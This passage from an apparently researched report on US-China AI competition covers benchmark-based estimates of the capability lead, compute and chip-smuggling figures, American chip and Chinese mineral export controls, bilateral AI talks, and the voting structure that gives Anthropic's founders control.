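The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so researchers can compare models released years apart, even after newer models have mastered the older tests. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used the same index and estimated the lead at about six and a half months, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026).

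These figures are approximate, because every score has a margin of error. In data from late 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, with a range of 139.8 to 153.2. That range includes the scores of OpenAI's o3, released five months before Qwen3-Max, and GPT-5.2, released more than two months after it. The true gap may also be longer, because the index leaves out internal models and most of China's best models are open-weight models, which tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

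Moonshot described Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that a joint American and British government assessment put K3 closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. The assessment covers only one kind of skill, and the American government was not a neutral judge. The White House accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned chips in Thailand and of distilling American models, accusations that China's embassy called entirely unfounded. But Barry's separate measurement of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, gave a similar lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, so politics probably didn't distort the assessment much.

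### What people prefer

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, gives a much smaller gap. It uses rankings from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In March 2026, the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. War on the Rocks cites this gap of 2.7 percent, down from 17 percent in 2023, as evidence that American leadership has weakened.

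A percentage is a misleading way to express the difference. Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the number of points between two players matters:

chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the difference in points. With a difference of 39, the American model should win about 56 percent of the votes, excluding ties. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave that share unchanged but shrink the percentage gap between the two scores from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent.

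Winning 56 percent of votes is still a narrow lead, and the trend since 2023 is real. However, people can only vote on what they can judge, which often means style and fairly short tasks. Faster, Please!'s *Down with American data centers! Up with Chinese AI!* describes how Kimi K3 debuted at the top of an Arena coding ranking in July 2026, ahead of every leading American model, on tasks such as building websites. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still ahead on many broader measures. The ranking is good evidence that K3 was pleasant and useful for everyday coding, but it can't be used to calculate how many months separate the two countries.

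### Where the chips go

The United States leads China by much more in compute than on any test of AI models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI made this estimate in October 2026 from customs records and data on Chinese production. Customs records are useful here because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains.

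Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, reports that the American share was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received 18 percent of the chips by number, so the average chip sent there had a little over half the computing power of the worldwide average.

Smuggling makes China's share harder to measure. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimated the total amount smuggled in two ways, one using allegations that chips were diverted from their legal destinations, adjusted for false and missed cases, and the other using reports about the resale market in China. The two estimates overlapped, and together they suggest that smugglers brought in the equivalent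 of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

Other ways of counting give quite different ratios. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of AI supercomputers by location, although companies abroad can use many of them over the internet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counted chips by owner and found that Chinese companies together held less compute than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The consultancy BCG (2026) counted data centers of every kind, including many that have little to do with AI.

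| What is counted | Period | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data center capacity | End of 2025 | more than 50 GW | 31 GW | about 1.6 | BCG |
| AI supercomputer performance, by location | 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 5 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| New AI compute received | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | about 10% | 7 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute owned | End of 2025 | 71% (five hyperscalers only) | just over 5% | about 13 | Epoch AI |

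Chinese developers can use more compute than the chips in China provide, because they also rent chips abroad. IFP estimated that China would have access to about 4.6 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Chips made in China account for about 1.7 million of these, smuggled chips and rented foreign ones for about 1 million each, and legal imports for 850,000. IFP expects the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented compute would account for the largest part of the increase, nearly tripling to 2.8 million.

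Two earlier estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* both put China's compute at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents in April 2026. One was based on the supply of chips, and the other on how much compute China's models need for training and use. Although the two agree, ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is right to within a factor of ten. The five American developers with the most compute used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than IFP expects all of China to have access to a year later.

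Chinese production is unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028, when Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and to get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. The memory gap would have narrowed from 73 to 1 in 2026 to 11 to 1, but Huawei's chips would have fallen further behind.

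### Huawei's data center in Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026 and cost $6.4 billion. It is one of China's largest AI data centers, but it has only 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei doesn't publish enough information to calculate directly how many chips the site holds, so Epoch AI started with satellite images. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that analysts count and measure the cooling units to work out how much heat they can remove, and therefore roughly how much electricity the computers use. They then use Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation to infer which chips are likely to be inside. They estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.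 As a check, they compared their power estimate with the capacity of the site's substation and backup generators.

The images also show how quickly Huawei is building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, with the equivalent of 19,000 H100s. The site's capacity doubled by May 2026 and doubled again by August. Epoch AI projects that it will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, but Colossus 2 is growing too. Horinger is better evidence of how hard it is for China to build a giant data center from its own chips than of how much compute the country has, since the site holds less than 2 percent of the compute that IFP thinks China can use.

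### From sixteen times the compute to thirteen months

If the United States has so much more compute, its lead of about seven months looks surprisingly short. IFP calculated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, twice the lead it observed, and it attributes the difference to distillation. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation concerned with AI risk, compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

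These numbers fit a simple rule. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings of compute, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months:

expected lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

The observed US lead of 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings of compute, or a fourfold advantage. Chinese developers therefore perform as if they had four times as much compute as they do. A rate of 3.25 months per doubling implies that growing compute and better methods together make training at the frontier about 13 times as effective each year. If that pace slowed, the same compute advantage would produce a longer lead.

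The result depends heavily on the starting ratio. The calculations below keep the value of a doubling fixed and use some other ratios researchers have proposed, including BCG's ratio of eight, which comes from the research firm Exponential View.

| American compute for each unit in China | Expected lead | Left to explain if the real lead is 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
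| 8 | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 7 | 9.1 months | 2.6 months |
| 5 | 7.5 months | 1 month |

The United States is very unlikely to have 16 times as much total compute as China, although 80,000 Hours describes the ratio that way. If China has access to 4.6 million H100 equivalents, the United States would need about 74 million, almost four times as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The ratio is more plausible for training compute, as Live Trading News describes it. Chinese companies could have a smaller share of their chips free for training than American companies do, for example because they need the rest to serve customers, but outsiders can't easily check this.

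National totals of compute may also be the wrong comparison. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that progress depends on how much compute a single project has, and both countries divide theirs among many companies. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If China combined its companies' chips in one national project, it could gain on the United States without acquiring more chips.

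A second problem is that IFP's estimate of distillation is essentially what remains after accounting for compute. It would therefore include anything else that helps Chinese developers, such as published research, more efficient training methods and experience gained at American companies. The evidence of large-scale copying is fairly strong if one accepts Anthropic's account that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. But the number of messages doesn't show how many months the copying saved.

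Competitors can learn a lot without distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Some developers that built reasoning models after OpenAI also used several times less training compute. But Epoch AI thinks such spillovers are probably too small to make up for a large shortage of compute, so distillation may still matter.

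The observed lead is also uncertain. If the real lead were nine months, as some private benchmarks suggest, only four months would need explaining even with a sixteenfold advantage. IFP's calculation is therefore good evidence that China's models are better than its chips alone would allow, but weak evidence that distillation accounts for exactly half the gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese developers face export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If it did, researchers could test the theory better, although they would still have to separate the effects of the export controls from those of the crackdown.

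### Talent, electricity and data

Qian argues that China's many engineers, plentiful electricity and abundant data are weak evidence of progress at the frontier, although some people expect them to let China catch up despite its shortage of chips. In Qian's view, people often mistake resources for capabilities and official ambitions for achievements.

Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 still did. Researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Chinese companies have trouble attracting these researchers home because they pay roughly an eighth as much as American companies and have fewer chips for experiments.

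That study covers only people who had already moved to the United States, so it provides little evidence about graduates who never leave China. A Stanford analysis cited by TIME found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1 had never left China for study or work. According to 80,000 Hours, over half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and more and more of them are staying there. China can therefore produce strong research teams even if few emigrants return. Qian argues more convincingly that changes in where people work are too slow to overturn the American lead within the short period that debates about slowing AI development usually concern.

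China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian counters that China generates less per person and that industry uses almost two thirds of that electricity. The per-person comparison is not very helpful, because a data center needs spare power near its site, whatever the country's population. Qian's stronger argument is that electricity is useless for AI without chips and memory.

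Xataka cites an estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as Chinese ones, so a data center using Chinese chips would have 40 percent as much compute as one using Nvidia's with the same power supply. Cheap electricity can make up for this inefficiency if China has enough chips to install, but Huawei's output suggests that it doesn't have enough.

Chinese and American developers pre-train their models on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting what people write there. The argument that China has an advantage in data rests on the enormous amount of information its government and companies collect about a huge population, but Chinese companies have little reason to share their data with one another.

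Raw data also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 percent to 55 percent. Post-training needs specialised material, such as difficult tasks whose answers a computer can check. Surveillance footage can't replace this material, and China's industry for producing it is still young.

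### Does it matter who has the best model?

Qian treats the spread of AI through the economy as largely separate from progress at the frontier. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding considers the spread more important than frontier progress. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power mainly by raising productivity across a whole economy, which takes decades. To benefit most, a country needs large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to particular jobs, but it need not have made the breakthrough itself.

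One of Ding's cases is how the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Germany led in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States spread machine tools and standardised manufacturing through far more of its economy. Japan later led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, which was quicker to use computers across many industries. If AI follows the same pattern, a seven-month lead matters little to a factory or hospital that needs years to reorganise its work.

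China's government seems to be relying on widespread adoption and repeated improvement of AI instead of one breakthrough model, an approach described in *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan listed scientific research, education and government services among the areas where China wants to use AI. Under its "AI+" initiative, the government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. In *China is betting on spreading AI*, Choyleva (2026) argues that China's ability to deploy AI widely may matter more to the rest of Asia than who has the smartest new model.

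Data on AI use give this view some support. BCG projected that China, with about 17 percent of the world's population, would process more than half of the world's tokens in the second quarter of 2026. More than 85 percent of Chinese people see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with fewer than 45 percent of Americans. China also installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, although BCG puts its robot density at only half the American level.

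But China could process half the world's tokens with about a tenth of the world's compute only if its models need very little compute per token or the count is inflated. A token also counts the same whether it helps design a drug or write an advertisement. The figures on Chinese models' popularity abroad have similar problems. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* describes Chinese open models as growing from 1.2 percent of global AI use at the end of 2024 to 30 percent over the course of 2025, but those figures come from OpenRouter, which handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens. Chinese models also overtook American ones in downloads from Hugging Face in 2025, but downloads don't show whether anyone used the models.

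Other measures of use favour the United States. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low Chinese prices explain some of that difference, and a factory that gets a good model for almost nothing may benefit more than one that pays the full American price. Revenue therefore measures the gains to developers better than the gains to the economy.

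Ding's theory doesn't necessarily favour China, either. In earlier research, Ding found that China was weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. China may also miss its AI+ targets, and a company that installs an agent to meet a target may not become more productive. Comparing similar firms in both countries before and after they adopted AI would provide better evidence.

The lead in compute would still matter if Ding is right, because a country needs chips to run models as well as to train them. China's more efficient models reduce the number of chips it needs, but agents can use orders of magnitude more tokens than chatbots. A shortage of chips could therefore slow the spread of AI in China even if its models are good enough for most work.

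## How do governments use AI supply chains against each other?

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, which is partly why they are scarce there. China, in turn, restricts exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. Each government can withhold something the other can't quickly replace, and each has used that power in negotiations. The American controls have limited Chinese developers' compute, but they have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips.

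### How trade becomes power

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives a country power over a partner that would suffer more from losing it. Suppose a small country sells half its exports to a large neighbour, which gets only 1 percent of its imports from the small country. The neighbour can threaten to stop trading, but the same threat from the small country would have little effect. Hirschman argued that a large state could create such dependence deliberately by steering its trade towards smaller partners. Hardly anyone noticed the book at the time, but the economist Barry Eichengreen writes that the field it founded, geoeconomics, has come back "with a vengeance".

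*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Banks around the world send payment instructions through one messaging service, SWIFT, because a central system is cheaper than thousands of separate links. Companies build such hubs for efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub can use it to cut off a rival, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. The state can also collect information about everyone who uses the hub. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few people could watch all the others.

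To use a hub in these ways, a state needs physical or legal control over it, and the domestic laws and agencies to give orders to the companies involved. The United States and its allies had both in financial messaging. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

The chip industry has similar hubs. TSMC's most advanced factories are in Taiwan and ASML is Dutch, but American export law also covers many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. China's power over gallium is closer to what Hirschman described, because other countries simply buy the metal from China. Cobalt is in between, because Chinese refineries process much of the ore that other countries mine.

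### When price matters and when supply does

A country that controls an input can charge more for it or refuse to sell it. How much a higher price hurts depends on the input's share of the buyer's costs:

percentage rise in unit cost ≈ input's share of unit cost × percentage rise in its price

A gallium supplier can put far more pressure on chipmakers by stopping shipments than by raising the price. If gallium is 0.01 percent of an accelerator's cost, tripling its price adds only 0.02 percent to that cost, while running out of it stops production.

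A government can do more harm by raising the price of an input when that input is a large part of the buyer's costs. If electricity made up 40 percent of the cost of running a data center, doubling its price would raise that cost by 40 percent. Akimitsu notes that electricity is the largest cost of running a model, but only a small share of the total once hardware is included. High electricity prices would therefore hurt a company that had already bought its chips, but have much less effect on the full cost of a new data center.

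For large price rises, the formula gives an upper limit, because buyers find ways to use less. The US Department of Energy estimates that doubling the price of heavy rare earths would reduce the amount used in certain magnets by about 43 percent. Other suppliers can also respond. If one country restricts copper, the many others with reserves can expand production until the price falls again, though new mines take years to open.

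If a government blocks exports of a mineral such as gallium, factories that depend on them have to stop when their stocks run out. A data center that can't buy new chips can keep using the ones it has for years, and falls behind only as its competitors add more. Renting chips abroad is riskier than owning them, because the foreign owner can cut off access immediately.

### American chip controls since 2022

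On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency in charge of most export controls, restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Its stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation. Nvidia could still sell its H800 chip to China because the chip's slower connections to other chips kept it within the rules. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the test of connection speed with one of performance density, roughly how much computing power a chip has for its size. BIS also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to prevent companies from sending chips to China through them.

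In January 2025, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule exempted 18 allies and partners and capped chip imports by many other countries. It also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. At the same time, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

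In September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by companies on its blacklists. Until then, a listed company could avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. About six weeks later, following trade talks with China, the United States suspended this "Affiliates Rule" until November 10, 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*).

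The Trump administration also allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it is the most advanced chip that China can buy with a licence (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

Chinese companies could get better chips by renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips, as companies built data centers there to serve customers in China. The October 2023 rules banned exporting chips to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it was unclear whether this covered renting them.

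Under a US rule in force since November 19, 2026, companies need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a certain amount of compute to Chinese companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. To rent a million H100s without a licence, Chinese companies would have to divide them among more than 1,300 unconnected data centers.

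National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips already installed. Data centers that were serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Chips used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the customer belongs to an American company and the exporter files monthly reports. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

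The monthly reports must identify the buyers, their parent companies, and the type and number of chips. Data centers elsewhere must be able to show who owns their customers. The new rule therefore gives Washington some of the panopticon effect as well as a chokepoint. American officials can learn who is buying chips and for whom, which should also make smuggling easier to detect.

The legal basis for controlling remote access is less secure. BIS used to advise companies that renting out compute was not an export, because the provider sent nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that it thought it needed a new law. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always prohibited such rentals. If a court disagreed, the United States would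 still have legal control over the chips but lack the domestic authority to control who uses them, much as Farrell and Newman found with the internet.

### Chinese controls on minerals and technology

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, and in 2024 it banned their export to the United States. Gallium prices outside China then rose sharply. Because gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost, the increase should have made almost no difference to chip prices.

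Rare earths gave Beijing more bargaining power. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, China introduced export controls on rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, reducing supplies to the United States and other countries. It expanded the controls in October, shortly after the Affiliates Rule took effect. At a summit in South Korea later that month, China agreed to suspend the expansion and the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule, each for a year, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* (2025), a Greek article relaying a Financial Times report.

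China's commerce ministry described this deal as a suspension, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. Shortages continued. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the White House listed minerals in short supply, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and reported only that China would address American concerns, according to Financial News (2026). In September, the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels".

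Under a licensing system, officials can slow exports by taking longer to process applications, without announcing a ban. That could explain why the shortages lasted, though weak production or higher demand could also have contributed.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on AI technology itself. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to install a restricted model on machines abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for new open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent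 misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies have to register exports of these technologies in advance until the government publishes a final list.

The draft would affect foreign customers who want to run a closed Chinese model on their own machines more than those who use open weights. It could matter more if Chinese companies published the weights of fewer of their best models. The United States had little reason to copy the draft because American companies already keep the weights of their strongest models private, and it repealed its own control on weights a month later.

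### Have the chip controls worked?

The best evidence that the controls work is how little compute China has, since Chinese companies would presumably buy far more Nvidia chips if they could. Chinese developers also seem to depend on foreign chips for new models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented Nvidia chips. A company that wants looser controls might exaggerate such a forecast, but a Chinese developer also has reasons not to tell investors it is about to fall behind.

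The Institute for Progress's forecast of China's compute, made before the new rule, gives a rough idea of how much the rule could achieve. If the rule stopped all foreign rental and nothing replaced the lost compute, China would have about 6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million, which would still be more than in 2026.

The effect will probably be smaller. BIS will decide on licence applications case by case, and Chinese companies can still rent small amounts. Some may turn to smugglers. Enforcement also depends on countries such as Malaysia, which earn money from these data centers. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

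The strongest argument against the controls is that they help Chinese chipmakers by removing their toughest competitor. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build up its own chip industry. If Chinese companies were turning down better chips, that would suggest Beijing considers independence worth a temporary loss of compute. But low orders don't necessarily reflect what developers wanted, because Washington and Beijing were also at an impasse over H200 sales in May 2026, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

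Two historical cases lend some support to this argument. Farrell and Newman write that Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables before the First World War, and that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless communication. Akimitsu cites research showing that French regions protected from British competition during the Napoleonic blockade developed mechanised industry that outlasted the blockade. But France could obtain the machines it needed to start production, whereas Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Huawei also produces far less AI compute than Nvidia. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, though he belongs to the government responsible for the controls and has an obvious interest in saying so.

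The export controls on chips seem to have been much better at limiting China's compute than at keeping its models far behind. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones despite the chip shortage, though nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

Whether the controls have succeeded also depends on their purpose. They are poorly suited to keeping AI out of China's armed forces, because some military uses need few chips and a rival can adapt published models. They are better suited to slowing large training runs. They can win concessions in negotiations only if Washington is willing to relax them, and relaxing them would reduce their effect on China's compute.

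### How long it takes to rebuild refining

China's power over minerals should be easier to reduce than America's power over chips, because it comes mostly from refineries, which other countries can build, rather than from mineral deposits.

Expanding gallium supply requires the least new construction, because companies can add equipment to plants that already process aluminium or zinc ore and recover the gallium it contains. A 2016 study cited by Akimitsu estimated that existing plants could supply five times current production. Since China introduced its controls in 2023, companies have announced recovery projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan, South Korea and the United States. China's controls have therefore encouraged its customers to find other suppliers, just as the American controls have done with chips.

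The outlook for other minerals is more mixed:

| Material | How other countries could reduce their dependence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Recover it at existing aluminium and zinc plants | Competing with cheap Chinese gallium |
| Graphite | Mine and refine it, or make it from petroleum coke | China also makes 91–94% of synthetic battery-grade graphite |
| Cobalt | Refine it outside China or use cobalt-free batteries | The Democratic Republic of the Congo has half the reserves |
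| Rare earths | Mine in countries such as Brazil and Australia, then build refineries | The alternative magnets are about a tenth as strong |
| Tungsten | Open mines in allied countries and recycle scrap | Substitutes reduce the need for it but don't remove it |

A country that also needs new ore has to wait much longer. Building a mine at a known deposit takes four to five years, and going from discovery to production can take a decade or more. Akimitsu expects refineries to take longer still, because companies won't build them while Chinese refiners can charge less.

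Governments can help by guaranteeing a minimum price. Suppose a new refinery needs $300 per kilogram to cover its costs, and Chinese refiners lower their price to $200. If the government pays the $100 difference, the refinery can stay open. This costs taxpayers money for as long as the price war lasts, but it makes the price war less attractive to Chinese refiners, who lose revenue without driving out their competitor. Governments can also promise to buy the refinery's output, so that banks are willing to finance its construction.

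Neither measure would produce much refined metal in time for a crisis next year. The United States and its allies would need stockpiles to cover the gap, especially for rare earths and tungsten. A large stockpile also weakens the threat, since a supplier gains less from stopping exports if factories can keep running for years.

### What Washington and Beijing discussed in autumn 2026

Alongside these restrictions, the two governments have started to talk about the risks of AI. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, China announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The United States did not make a similar announcement at first.

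In September, at a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), the Chinese text refers to AI, while the American text uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for the incident channel beforehand.

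If an AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other, for example, an incident line could help officials find out quickly whether the attack was intentional. It would not require either country to limit its AI development. Trump told reporters after the summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China. That is much longer than the average lead Epoch AI measured. Trump also opposed opening up American AI development to China.

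The trade truce was due to expire on November 10, but the two sides extended it by two months, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum safeguards for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

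The following day, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Even a written commitment would be hard to check, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is technically involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make.

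The American and Chinese armed forces hold separate talks on avoiding accidents. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and in Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Bessent said that the understanding on military AI was unrelated to competition between the two countries, and that the United States would continue to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

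## Who has power over the leading AI companies?

Outsiders have few ways to make a frontier developer act against its wishes. Founders control most of the votes at several of these companies, so ordinary shareholders have little say. Customers and suppliers can make a decision expensive but can rarely dictate it. The US government has the strongest tools, but when it used some of them against Anthropic in 2026, the company kept its limits on military use of its models.

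### Votes and board seats at Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 stock filing separates owning the company from running it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% of general votes |
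| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters only |
| N | Business partners | None, except where the law requires it |

General votes cover most questions put to shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can direct 50.1 percent of the total. Each founder also owns ordinary shares, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts at 1.6 percent of the votes after the offering. If all seven vote together, they have:

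50.1 + (7 × 1.6) = 61.3 percent

Someone who bought every other voting share in the company would have only 38.7 percent. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, but they receive Class N shares, which give even its largest partners little say.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it could replace most of the directors with people who would. Its power over the founders is less clear. The newsletter writer thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Under earlier rules described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust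 therefore looks like better protection against outside investors than against the people who created it.

The founders also have a role in choosing directors. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister.

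If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days in the company that holds their special share, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share has no value or votes, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The founders are unlikely to lose control soon, since all seven have stayed for five years.

### Control at the other developers

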